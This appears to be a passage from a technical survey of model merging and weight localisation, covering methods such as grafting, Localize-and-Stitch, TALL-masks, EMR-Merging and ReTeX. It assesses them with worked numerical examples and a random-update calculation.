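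The grafts often did better on unfamiliar data too. A sentiment model trained on news text scored 77.6% on film reviews, and its graft scored 84.6%. A QNLI model scored 62.1% on SNLI, a different sentence-comparison task, and its graft scored 80.1%. Grafting helped little or not at all when the new data resembled the training data.

Panigrahi and colleagues take this as a sign that the graft captures the core of the skill and leaves out quirks of the training set. A simpler explanation is that undoing most of fine-tuning undoes most of its overfitting, whichever weights keep their fine-tuned values. The researchers also tried WiSE-FT, which moves every weight part of the way back to its pretrained value. It balanced performance on familiar and unfamiliar data better than grafting in one case and worse in another. Since a method that selects no weights can produce similar gains, the gains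 are weak evidence about where the skill is located.

### Models trained with AdamW

All of these grafts came from models trained with SGD. When Panigrahi and colleagues repeated the experiment with AdamW on SST-2 and QNLI, they found no sparse graft that performed well. They did find such grafts after adding an L1 penalty on the total distance the weights moved during fine-tuning.

A simplified calculation shows why the optimiser could matter this much. Suppose that one weight has a constant gradient of 1 and 1,000 others have constant gradients of 0.01. To a first approximation, moving a weight reduces the loss by its gradient times the distance moved.

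| | Contribution of the first weight | Contribution of the other 1,000 | Share preserved by keeping only the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD (distance proportional to gradient) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 | 91% |
| Adam (equal distances) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 10 | 9% |

Both optimisers reduce the loss, but Adam spreads the improvement over many weights that each contribute a little. An L1 penalty of 0.02 per unit of distance would stop the 1,000 weights from moving, because moving any of them would add more to the penalty than it would take off the loss.

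A later experiment supports this explanation. In their 2026 comparison of optimisers for reinforcement learning, Mukherjee and colleagues also tested the two things Adam adds to SGD, which are momentum (a running average of past gradients) and the rescaling of each weight's step. SGD with momentum changed about 0.01% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, the same as plain SGD. RMSProp, which rescales steps but has no momentum, changed 13.5%, somewhat more than AdamW, so the rescaling spreads the changes across more weights.

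Panigrahi and colleagues report that SGD and AdamW reach similar accuracy on their tasks when the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, is held fixed. The same pretrained model can therefore learn the same task about equally well with either optimizer, but end up with a good sparse graft with only one of them. This suggests that the task alone does not determine where its knowledge goes.

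In another of their comparisons, BitFit, which trains only a network's biases (constants added to each unit's input, about 0.1% of RoBERTa's parameters), scored 87.8% on QNLI, almost the same as full fine-tuning. Yet grafting only the biases of a fully fine-tuned model onto the pretrained model does not work well. The biases can hold what the task requires, but full fine-tuning stores most of it in other parameters.

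Panigrahi and colleagues found that masks for the same task overlapped heavily across different sets of training examples. The task therefore seems to influence which weights matter when the pretrained model and training method are held fixed. It makes more sense to describe where one training procedure put an ability than where the ability is located in general.

The search behind the AdamW result may have missed a good mask. It starts from the weights that changed most, which are a poorer guide when Adam moves most weights by similar distances.

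A multi-task experiment in the same paper strengthens this doubt. One RoBERTa model was trained on eight tasks at once with AdamW and no L1 penalty. This time, searching for a mask for each task produced sparse masks that worked for their own task and for similar ones, with little overlap between tasks. Adding the L1 penalty made no clear difference.

They suggest that training on several tasks encourages a model to separate its skills. That may be right, but the searches also differed. The multi-task search started from an empty mask, whereas the single-task search started from the most-changed weights. Running both searches on both the single-task and multi-task AdamW models would help distinguish the effect of the training from that of the search.

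### Localize-and-Stitch

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, turned grafting into a merging method. They simplified the search so that the mask is just σ(S), rounded to zeros and ones at the end, and added a term that controls its size:

minimise L_t(θ_0 + σ(S) ∘ τ_t) + λ‖σ(S)‖_1

The second term adds up the entries of σ(S), so a weight stays in the mask only if including it reduces the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. This λ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the threshold of a TALL-mask. The L1 penalty here shrinks the mask after fine-tuning, whereas the one in the AdamW experiment limited how far the weights moved during fine-tuning.

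With 64 labelled examples per class, He and colleagues found masks of 1% of the weights that preserved about 99% of the fine-tuned accuracy. They tested RoBERTa-base on 12 language tasks and the image model CLIP ViT-B/32 on eight vision tasks. They also ran the original grafting search on the same models:

| Average score | Fine-tuned | Localize-and-Stitch masks | Grafting masks |
|---|---|---|---|
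| 12 language tasks, separate models | 81.1% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 8 vision tasks, separate models | 90.5% | 89.5% | 87.1% |
| 12 language tasks, one merged model | – | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| 8 vision tasks, one merged model | – | 79.9% | 78.1% |

The two searches perform almost equally well on language, where the grafting masks merge slightly better. The new search is clearly better only on vision. He et al. suggest that grafting leaves its masks unfinished because it stops early.

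Ilharco and colleagues had fine-tuned the vision models with AdamW, without an L1 penalty to limit how far the weights moved, yet both searches still found good masks. "AdamW leaves no sparse graft" is therefore too broad as a general rule. The vision results do not contradict the AdamW result, however, because the models and tasks differ and these masks are 100 times denser than the first RoBERTa grafts. The language models, by contrast, were again trained with SGD.

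A third test used GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and three fine-tuned versions from a public repository. The masks kept about 95% of the average score, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because one of the three fine-tuned models had hardly any ability for a mask to preserve. It scored 27.3% on MMLU, a test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%.

Merging, or "stitching", adds the masked task vectors to the pretrained weights and takes the average wherever masks overlap. In the five-weight example from the first section, suppose task A's mask keeps weights 3 and 5 and task B's mask keeps weights 2 and 5:

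| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, masked | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Task B, masked | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Stitched | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Plain sum of the full vectors | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.03 | −0.50 |

Stitching gives weight 3 exactly the change from task A, while in the plain sum task B's change reduces it. Stitching works fairly well in practice. Task arithmetic with a tuned scaling factor scored 67.5% on the language tasks and 70.1% on the vision tasks, well below the stitched models.

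The stitched models still perform much worse than the separate grafts. On vision, the average drops from 89.5% to 79.9%, and on a texture recognition task the score drops from 78.1% to 62.9%. Averaging at shared positions cannot explain much of this, because the eight masks together cover only about 7% of the weights and so overlap little. The other tasks' changes also alter the inputs to each task's own weights, so masks can interfere with each other even when they share almost no weights.

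### Masks on larger language models

Searching for a mask by gradient descent requires labelled data and a trainable number for every weight, which takes a lot of memory and compute for large models. More recent methods usually score the weights directly and keep those with the highest scores.

Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, did this for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They used AdamW to fine-tune separate versions for mathematics, coding and following precise instructions, among other skills. Near the end of training, undoing the change to weight i raises the loss by roughly ½ H_i τ_i², where H_i measures how sharply the loss curves as that weight varies. Adam already keeps a running average v_i of each weight's squared gradients, which can stand in for H_i. The score is therefore

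s_i = τ_i² · v_i

and costs almost nothing to compute if the developers saved the optimiser's state. It treats each weight separately, so it cannot detect two weights that matter only in combination.

With 40% of the changes kept, the mathematics model solved 32.5% of a set of competition problems, compared with 31.6% for the full fine-tuned model. With 20% kept, the coding model scored 83.4% on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 78.8% for the full model. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the second gain is about eight problems. Both results are at least good evidence that most of the changes were unnecessary for these tests.

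These tasks require long written answers instead of a choice between a few labels, and the masks were not trained to do well on them. A learned mask might be much smaller. We therefore can't conclude from these densities that abilities are spread more widely in large models than in RoBERTa.

The scoring rule also influences where the ability appears to be. Mahdavinia and colleagues compared their curvature-based masks with masks that kept the most-changed weights. Both kinds again kept 40% of the changes, and both preserved the fine-tuned performance. For the mathematics model, the curvature-based mask kept 82% of the changes in one matrix of the fifth layer, while the other mask kept 42%. In the first layer's query matrix, which helps determine which words the model attends to, the figures were about 1% and 30%. A researcher who had computed only one of these masks could easily have misjudged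 where the model's mathematical ability is located.

All these masks apply to a whole input at once. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) describes a finer method for studying facts learned in fine-tuning. It switches whole components between their pretrained and fine-tuned weights, and can do so separately at each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can then test which components need their fine-tuned weights and at which tokens.

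Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) also select whole components in *CASS*, choosing attention heads and neurons because they regard these as the units in which the network computes. A neuron's score is its average activity on the task multiplied by the size of its output weights. A head's score measures how much more it contributes on this task than on average across the tasks being merged. CASS keeps the fine-tuning changes in the top-scoring 20% of heads and neurons and returns the others to their pretrained weights. It needs only a few unlabelled examples per task and takes seconds.

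Neither score depends directly on how much fine-tuning changed a component. The mask can include a neuron because it is highly active, even if its weights hardly changed. A head's score also depends on the other tasks, so adding a fifth task to a set of four can change which heads are assigned to coding. This makes sense for merging, but it is odd if the selected heads are supposed to show where coding ability is located.

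For three language models, Li and colleagues report how well the fine-tuned versions perform after masking. The last column compares the improvement that remains with the full improvement from fine-tuning:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Masked | Improvement preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 8 tasks | 47.0 | 85.9 | 79.3 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 4 tasks | 0.720 | 1.000 | 0.910 | 68% |
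| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 4 tasks | 0.768 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 89% |

For the larger Qwen model, a score of 0.975 suggests that almost nothing was lost, and Li and colleagues conclude that the remaining changes are largely redundant. Some individual results were weaker than the averages. On instruction following, for example, that model preserved only about half of its improvement. In merged models, Li and colleagues compared their masks with random masks over heads and neurons. The random masks gave no consistent benefit and made the merged RoBERTa worse, while CASS helped. This supports CASS as a merging tool but doesn't show how well a random 20% of components would preserve a single task. Li and colleagues decline to interpret their head results as strict localisation.

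They also tried choosing the components from the pretrained model and letting only those change during fine-tuning. This preserved 84% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning in the 0.5B model and 67% in the 1.5B model, reversing the order in the table. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models tend to be more localised, based on experiments that switch attention heads off entirely. Which of the two Qwen models looks more localised depends on whether the mask is applied before or after fine-tuning.

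## Recovering each task from a merged weight vector

The masks in the previous section keep part of a single task's vector. In 2024, Wang and colleagues instead applied masks to the sum of many task vectors and recovered nearly all of each fine-tuned model's accuracy. They concluded that the knowledge for each task survives merging and that different tasks mostly use different weights. The recovery is well established for image classifiers, but the conclusion about separate weights depends on how the masks are made.

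### Erased information or interference

When Wang and colleagues merged eight image classifiers by task arithmetic, average accuracy fell from 92.8% to 71.5%. They considered two explanations. Adding the task vectors might erase information. For example, if one task changes a weight by +0.3 and another changes it by −0.3, the changes cancel out. Alternatively, the merged weights might still contain the information, but the other tasks' changes might interfere with its use.

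To separate the two, they randomly divided the weights into eight equal parts, one per task, and fine-tuned a model for each task, changing only that task's part. No two tasks changed the same weight, so adding the vectors could not erase anything.

| | Separate models | Merged model | Merged, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights free to change | 92.8% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| One random eighth per task | 89.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |

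Merging did just as much damage when the tasks shared no weights. A network with two weights in a row shows how this can happen. Its output is w2·(w1·x), and both weights start at 1. Fine-tuning on task A changes w2 to 2, so the output becomes 2x. Fine-tuning on task B changes w1 to −1, so the output becomes −x. The merged network has both changes and outputs −2x, which is wrong for both tasks even though each task's change is intact. Resetting w1 to 1 restores the output 2x, which is correct for task A. In the same way, anyone who knows which eighth of the weights belongs to which task can restore each of the eight classifiers exactly.

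A scaling factor α below 1 could also weaken a task's changes, even in weights that no other task changes. Wang and colleagues normally try values of α up to 1, which leaves the changes at full strength, and they would have chosen 1 if it had prevented the loss.

Interference alone can cause a loss of this size. It is less clear whether it causes all of the loss in ordinary merging, where the tasks change the same weights and some changes cancel. The two rows of the table could therefore have similar totals for partly different reasons. The experiment also bears on localisation. Each task lost only three points of accuracy when its changes had to fit into a random eighth of the weights, so these tasks evidently did not need any particular weights.

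Later work on language models also suggests that overlapping changes are not the main problem. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) merged groups of eight fine-tuned models and compared the resulting performance losses with several measures of conflict between weights, such as how often two task vectors have opposite signs. These measures barely correlated with the losses, but differences between the models' activations correlated strongly. The losses also depended much more on the task than on the merging method. With a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, all five methods reduced accuracy at spotting duplicate questions from 88.0% to exactly 63.2%, which suggests that the merged models gave the same answer for every pair of questions. Four of the five kept accuracy on film reviews at about 94%, compared with 96.0%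 before merging.

*Model Merging* (2026) notes that "interference" has no formal definition yet, and uses the term for any interaction between tasks that hinders merging. In that broad sense, two changes that cancel also interfere, so the two hypotheses are no longer alternatives. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) measures interference in a model's behaviour and finds that it depends on the inputs as well as on the pair of tasks. A merged model can look fine on prompts in the format used for fine-tuning and still show interference on plain text, a difference that no list of weight positions could reveal.

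### Deriving the TALL-mask

Ordinary fine-tuning does not assign weights to tasks in advance, so Wang and colleagues needed a way to choose each task's mask afterwards. They looked for the mask that brings the merged vector as close as possible to the task's own vector:

minimise ‖m_t ∘ τ_MTL − τ_t‖_1 over all masks m_t

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences over all weights. Each entry of the mask affects only one term of this sum, so the best mask can be found one weight at a time. At any given weight there are two options:

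- Keeping the merged value leaves an error of |τ_MTL − τ_t|.
- Discarding it leaves an error of |0 − τ_t| = |τ_t|.

The best mask keeps the merged value when the first error is no larger than the second. Squaring the errors would give the same mask, because the smaller error also has the smaller square. Computing the mask does not require running the network, unlike the gradient searches used for grafting.

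Wang and colleagues then added the threshold λ:

m_t = 1 when |τ_t| ≥ λ |τ_MTL − τ_t|, and 0 otherwise

If the merged vector is a plain sum, τ_MTL − τ_t is the total of the other tasks' changes. The rule therefore keeps a weight when task t's change to it is at least λ times as large as the other tasks' total change.

Here is the rule at λ = 1 for three tasks and four weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
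|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A's change | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Task B's change | 1 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Task C's change | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Merged value | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Tasks whose masks keep it | A | A and B | A and C | none |

At weight 1, task A's change of 5 exceeds the other tasks' total of 1, while task B's change of 1 is below the other tasks' total of 5. At weight 3, the merged value has the wrong sign for task B, and B's mask discards it.

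Fine-tuning on each of the three tasks changes weight 4 by +2, yet no mask keeps this weight. The merged change is the sum, +6, so keeping it would leave each task with an error of 4, while discarding it leaves an error of only 2. Wang and colleagues call a weight that no mask keeps "catastrophic", which is a strange label here because all three tasks change the weight by the same amount.

Lowering λ lets more merged values pass. At λ = 1, the merged value must lie between 0 and 2τ_t. At λ = 0.4, it can differ from τ_t by up to 2.5|τ_t|, so any value between −1.5τ_t and 3.5τ_t passes, including some with the opposite sign to τ_t. In the example, task B's mask would keep the merged value of 1 at weight 3, even though task B's own change was −3. All three masks would keep weight 4.

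These are the L1 distances from each task's own vector:

| | No mask | Mask at λ = 1 | Mask at λ = 0.4 | Everything discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 7 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Task B | 14 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Task C | 15 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

For tasks B and C, the mask at λ = 0.4 produces a vector further from the task's own vector than an empty mask would. Wang and colleagues choose λ for each task from 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, using accuracy on labelled validation examples. The derivation supports only λ = 1, which is not on the list. At any of the listed values, the mask keeps every weight it would keep at λ = 1, plus some that make the approximation worse.

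The successful masks are therefore not the ones closest to the task vector. A likely reason is that λ = 1 discards too much. If eight task vectors are unrelated and similar in size, the other seven tasks' changes to a weight typically add up to about √7 ≈ 2.6 times the task's own change, so a mask at λ = 1 would drop most of the weights. Keeping many irrelevant changes may hurt accuracy less than losing the task's own changes, in which case L1 distance is a poor guide to accuracy.

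### What the masks recovered, and at what cost in storage

The main tests used CLIP image classifiers of different sizes, with 8, 14 or 20 tasks. These are the normalised accuracies for 20 tasks:

| | ViT-B/32 (smaller) | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic, no masks | 66.8% | 78.0% |
| Magnitude masking | 82.1% | 96.5% |
| Magnitude pruning | 91.2% | 96.1% |
| TALL-masks on the task arithmetic vector | 99.2% | 98.9% |
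| TALL-masks on the TIES vector | 99.7% | 99.1% |

Merging 20 tasks without masks removed most of the smaller model's gain from fine-tuning. The merged model's average accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 56.1% for the pretrained model and 91.3% for the separate fine-tuned models. Applying TALL-masks to the same merged vector raised the average to 90.6%.

Magnitude masking and magnitude pruning are baselines with about the same storage budget. Magnitude masking also applies one mask per task to the merged vector, but selects the top 10% of weights by size instead of using the TALL rule. Magnitude pruning stores each task's largest changes separately instead of merging them. For 20 tasks, this budget holds about 8% of each task's changes, even without counting the space needed to record their positions.

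TALL-masks clearly beat both on the smaller model. On the larger one, magnitude masking comes within 2.4 points of them, even though it chooses weights much more crudely. The comparison also somewhat favours TALL-masks, because their threshold is tuned separately for each task, while magnitude masking uses 10% for every task.

The language results are good but less uniform. On 11 tasks with T5-large, a text model, TALL-masks recovered 96.2% of the fine-tuned accuracy with task arithmetic and 97.5% with TIES. Magnitude masking recovered 87.2%, and magnitude pruning recovered 81.4%, about the same as task arithmetic without masks. On a set of seven tasks, TALL-masks with task arithmetic reached 102.2%, so something besides recovery must have contributed, possibly the other tasks' weight changes or the choice of λ.

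Storage depends on how many weights fine-tuning can change. Write P′ for these, F for the frozen weights and T for the number of tasks. At 32 bits per number:

- Separate models take 32(T·P′ + F) bits.
- The masked version takes (64 + T)P′ + 32F bits.

The 64 is the number of bits needed to store one pretrained value and one merged value for each trainable weight, and each task's mask adds one bit per weight. ViT-B/32 has about 88 million trainable weights and 25 million frozen ones. For 20 tasks, separate models need about 57 gigabits of storage, and the masked version needs about 8.2. Each further task adds 0.09 gigabits to the masked version, instead of the 2.8 needed for a separate model. For ViT-L/14, masking reduces the 20-task total from 195.8 to 26.8 gigabits.

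This works very well as compression, but the claim about where knowledge is stored needs more care. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues for the statement that task information "provably survives" in merged weights, which overstates an experimental result. In the example above, task A's mask keeps one of weights 1 and 4 and discards the other, although both have a merged value of 6 and nothing else in the merged vector distinguishes them. Making the masks requires the original task vectors, so the masks carry some of the task information.

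### EMR-Merging

*EMR-Merging* (2024), short for "elect, mask and rescale", introduced a similar method that needs no data. At each position, the method finds the sign of the summed changes, then takes the largest change with that sign across tasks. All four sums in the example are positive, so the elected vector is (5, 2, 2, 2).

Each task's mask then keeps the positions where its own change has the same sign as the elected one. Finally, a single number per task rescales the masked vector so that its total absolute size matches that of the task's own vector:

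r_t = Σ|τ_t| ÷ Σ|m_t ∘ τ_elected|

| | Own changes | After masking | r_t | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | (5, 2, 2, 2) | (5, 2, 2, 2) | 1 | (5, 2, 2, 2) |
| Task B | (1, 2, −3, 2) | (5, 2, 0, 2) | 8/9 | (4.4, 1.8, 0, 1.8) |
| Task C | (0, −1, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 5/4 | (0, 0, 2.5, 2.5) |

Weight 4 is now correct for every task, because taking the largest change instead of the sum gives exactly +2. Weight 1 is still far too large for task B. Rescaling is an imprecise correction. For task C, it compensates for the discarded change at weight 2 by overshooting at two positions that were already right.

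Most of the accuracy gain comes from the masks. On eight image tasks with ViT-B/32, the separate models averaged 90.5%, while the elected vector alone scored 59.3%. Adding only the rescaling raised this to 71.9%, only the masks to 86.8%, and both to 88.7%.

However, the same masks and rescaling helped much less with a vector merged by task arithmetic, raising accuracy from 70.1% to 76.9%. A sum can have the right sign and still be much too large. For example, task B's change at weight 1 is 1 and the sum is 6, so a sign mask keeps that weight, but a TALL-mask at λ = 0.4 drops it. How well a mask recovers a task therefore depends on how the vectors were combined.

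With 30 image tasks, EMR-Merging still averaged 89.5%, compared with 93.0% for separate models and 42.5% for plain weight averaging. When eight language tasks were merged into one RoBERTa model, film review accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 93.4%, but the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical (a correlation, where 1 is perfect) fell much further, from 0.60 to 0.40.

### Small task vectors and robot policies

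The TALL rule compares a task's change to each weight with the total change from all the other tasks. If fine-tuning on a task moved the weights only slightly, almost all of its changes will be too small to pass this test, so its mask will be nearly empty even if those changes were important.

In 2026 tests on software engineering tasks, such as repairing code and detecting vulnerabilities, TALL-masks were the only method tested that generally avoided large losses when the merged models covered similar tasks in one programming language. When the tasks and languages differed more, TALL-masks also failed on some tasks, because large task vectors outweighed small ones. Scaling the small vectors up to match the large ones improved normalised accuracy on vulnerability detection by 63%. The mask had missed useful changes for that task because they were small.

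Robot control tasks are even harder to recover. *NestedVLA* (Du and Lin, 2026) tested merging on three control policies, all versions of one model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Used separately, the policies succeeded in 80.5% of attempts on average, compared with 23.0% after EMR-Merging and 14.8% after plain averaging. A baseline labelled TALL-mask reached 22.6%, but it seems to have selected weights by a simpler rule than the one derived above.

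One of the three benchmarks counts an attempt as successful only if the robot carries out five instructions in a row. The separate policy succeeded in 81.3% of attempts and EMR-Merging in 6.3%. If all five steps are equally hard and independent, those figures correspond to success rates of about 96% and 58% per step. Long sequences make the damage look larger than it would in a test of single decisions, such as image classification.

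In a check similar to the random-eighth experiment, Du and Lin also merged only the part of the model that handles images and language, and gave each task its own intact version of the part that controls movement. With two standard merging methods, success on the five-instruction benchmark fell to 0%, because the movement part no longer worked once its inputs had changed.

### Choosing the mask when nobody names the task

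TALL-masks and EMR-Merging both assume that someone says which task each input belongs to. In practice, a merged model may have to work that out. Son, Jung and Baik (2026), in *Training-free Task Classification for Multi-Task Model Merging*, do this without training another network. They run 32 examples from each task through the pretrained model and record the features it computes, which are lists of several hundred numbers. For each task they store the average, μ_t, and the main directions in which the features vary around it, V_t. A new input with features z then gets a residual for every task:

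R_t(z) = ‖(I − V_t V_tᵀ)(z − μ_t)‖

A task's residual is the part of the input's distance from the task average that the task's usual variation doesn't explain. The method picks the task with the smallest residual and applies its mask. It chose the correct task for 99.0% of inputs on the eight image tasks, compared with 95.8% for picking the task with the nearest average.

Their results also allow a comparison of the masking methods on the same models, all with predicted tasks:

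| | Separate models | EMR-Merging | TALL-masks, task arithmetic | TALL-masks, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | 92.8% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| ViT-B/32, 20 tasks | 91.3% | 86.1% | 89.6% | 82.2% |
| ViT-L/14, 8 tasks | 95.9% | 95.0% | 92.0% | 95.0% |
| ViT-L/14, 20 tasks | 94.8% | 92.2% | 89.6% | 91.4% |

TALL-masks with task arithmetic do better than EMR-Merging on the smaller model and worse on the larger one. Some scores are surprisingly low. TALL-masks with TIES reach 82.2% here on 20 tasks with ViT-B/32, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 91.1% with the task given. Wrongly identified tasks don't seem to explain the gap, since Son and colleagues found that perfect identification would add only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The cause may be different thresholds, in which case the near-perfect recovery in the original experiments depends quite heavily on tuning.

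They also tested inputs from six tasks that were not part of the merge, using the mask of whichever known task seemed closest. TALL-masks scored 62.6% with task arithmetic and 63.3% with TIES, well above the 44.3% of the unmasked task arithmetic model. But the pretrained model's published averages on the 8 and 14 tasks imply that it gets about 69% on these six, so using it with no mask or task vector would have been better.

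Image classification also requires selecting the right set of labels. Each task has its own final classification layer, so naming the task selects that layer as well as the mask. *Dynamic Model Merging with Multi-Layer Aggregated Routing Evidence* (2026) addresses both choices together, using evidence from several layers. Its best gains over the strongest earlier method were 2.19 percentage points on ViT-B/32 and 0.69 on ViT-L/14.

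### Predicting the difference instead of masking

A mask can only keep or discard what is in the merged vector. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model*, add something back instead. Their method, ReTeX, starts from the plain average of the fine-tuned models and trains a small network to predict an offset β_t for each task, such that

θ_merged + β_t ≈ θ_t

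The offset for each layer is a product of two thin matrices, one specific to the task and one shared by all tasks, so it has low rank and takes less space than a full task vector. Training uses only the weights of the fine-tuned models and no examples from the tasks. ReTeX identifies the task of a new input with the same kind of residual that Son and colleagues use.

On 8, 14 and 20 image tasks, ReTeX recovered between 98.3% and 99.5% of the separate models' accuracy, depending on the model and the number of tasks. With 30 tasks on ViT-B/32, it recovered 97.9%, compared with 64.2% for the weight average it started from. That is about as good as TALL-masks, but ReTeX does not need the task to be specified.

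On seven language tasks with T5-large, ReTeX recovered an average of 97.5% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, but recovery varied widely between tasks. On Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, ReTeX scored 95.0%, while the fine-tuned model reportedly scored 74.7%. Several unrelated merging methods also beat the fine-tuned model by more than ten points, so the 74.7% probably comes from a different set-up. Without Winogrande, the average recovery is about 92%. On WSC, a similar test, ReTeX scored 48.0% and the fine-tuned model 79.2%.

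ReTeX trains its offsets to reproduce the fine-tuned model, so large enough offsets could rebuild every task from any starting point, including the pretrained weights or random numbers. High accuracy after adding the offsets is therefore no evidence that the averaged weights contained the knowledge. The starting point does make some difference when the offsets are small. Jung and colleagues found that better merged models led to better recovery, and that this advantage shrank as the rank of the offsets grew.

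## How much of the recovery comes from the mask itself

TALL-masks have a milder form of the problem with ReTeX's trained offsets. Wang and colleagues compute each mask from the same task vector that it then helps to recover. The accuracy they report therefore depends on information in both the mask and the merged vector, and it is an open question how much of that information was in the merged vector.

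### One bit for each of 88 million weights

Each separate copy of the image model ViT-B/32 adds about 350 megabytes of storage, since it has 88 million weights at 32 bits each. A mask uses one bit per weight, or 11 megabytes.

A mask can store far more information than some of the tasks require. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and ten possible labels. Writing down every label would take about 60,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 200,000 bits, and a mask could hold more than 400 times that many.

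The 88 million bits are only an upper limit. If a mask keeps 23% of the weights in no particular pattern, ideal compression needs 0.78 bits per weight to store it, and any pattern reduces that further. *Model Merging* points out that the storage TALL-masks actually need depends on how well they compress. Many of the bits may also concern weights that hardly affect the output.

A task's mask depends partly on the other tasks. The TALL rule compares a task's change with the total change from all the other tasks, so removing one task from the merge can alter all the remaining masks. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, where they used merging to make training data easy to delete. With 500 users' models merged, deleting one user's data would mean retraining the other 499 models to rebuild their masks.

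### A model with random updates

A calculation with random numbers shows what a mask can add when there is no structure to find. Suppose eight task vectors consist entirely of independent draws from one Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The cosine measures how well two vectors line up, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

Take a single weight. Let u be task t's change to it, in units that give u a variance of 1, and let s be the total of the other T − 1 changes. Variances of independent numbers add, so s = √(T − 1)·z, where z also has a variance of 1. The TALL rule keeps the weight when |u| ≥ λ|s|, or equivalently when

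|z/u| ≤ 1/(λ√(T − 1))

Now plot u and z as the coordinates of a point. Every direction from the origin is equally likely, and the rule keeps the points within an angle φ = arctan(1/(λ√(T − 1))) of the u-axis. These points fill four wedges of angle φ, out of a full circle of 2π, so the expected mask density is

4φ/2π = (2/π)·arctan(1/(λ√(T − 1)))

For eight tasks, this is 23% at λ = 1, 48% at λ = 0.4 and 69% at λ = 0.2.

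The merged value at the weight is u + s. Writing E for an average over all weights, and m for the mask's entry (1 or 0), the cosine between the masked merged vector and τ_t is

cos = E[m·u·(u + s)] ÷ √(E[u²]·E[m·(u + s)²])

For a kept weight, s is as likely to have the same sign as u as the opposite one, so the products of u and s average out to zero. That leaves two quantities, which come from averaging over the wedges:

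- A = E[m·u²] = (2/π)(φ + sin φ cos φ)
- B = E[m·z²] = (2/π)(φ − sin φ cos φ)

The cosine is then A/√(A + (T − 1)B). Without a mask, A and B are both 1 and the cosine is 1/√8 = 0.35. With the mask at λ = 1, φ is 0.361, A is 0.441 and B is 0.0195. The cosine rises to 0.441/√(0.441 + 0.137) = 0.58, so the mask brings the merged vector much closer in direction to the task vector.

Next, leave task t out of the merged vector, so that the merged value is just s, and apply the same rule. It now compares |u| with λ|s − u|. At λ = 1 it keeps a weight when s lies between 0 and 2u, and these points fill two wedges of angle ψ = arctan(2/√7) = 0.647. The averages are:

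- E[m·u·s] = √7·sin²ψ/π = 0.306
- E[m·s²] = 7(ψ − sin ψ cos ψ)/π = 0.370

The cosine is 0.306/√0.370 = 0.50. Without a mask it is 0, because seven unrelated tasks contain no information about the eighth. All of the similarity comes from the mask, which selects the weights that the other tasks happened to change in a similar way.

The same steps at other thresholds give:

| | Cosine with τ_t, all eight tasks merged | Cosine with τ_t, only the other seven merged |
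|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.35 | 0 |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| λ = 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| λ = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| λ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

A strict mask can do nearly as well when the merged vector leaves out the task as when it includes it, but a loose mask lets through too many unrelated changes for that. Wang and colleagues choose λ between 0.2 and 0.6. As λ rises across this range, the share of the recovery that comes from the merged vector falls from nearly all to rather little.

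Real updates are not Gaussian. A few changes are much larger than the rest, and related tasks often change weights in similar ways.

A higher cosine also need not mean higher accuracy. With 20 tasks, the random model gives a cosine of 0.47 at λ = 0.4, down from 0.57 with eight, yet the normalised accuracy of TALL-masks on ViT-B/32 barely changed between 8 and 20 tasks (99.7% and 99.2%). Kuo and colleagues have a starker example, using L1 distance instead of the cosine. They merged language models that had each learned facts about one author, and compared two ways of masking the result. The one whose output was slightly closer to the original models gave the right answers a probability of 0.24, and the other 0.94. (The two methods also fine-tuned the original models differently.)

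### Masks on weights that know nothing of the task

A network can learn a new task through a mask alone. In Piggyback (2018), Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik froze the weights of a pretrained image network and learned a binary mask for each new task, which switched some weights off. The masked networks did about as well as fine-tuned ones. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports the same for a language model. A model masked for judging the sentiment of tweets also did well on film reviews, so the masks were not just relying on quirks of their training data.

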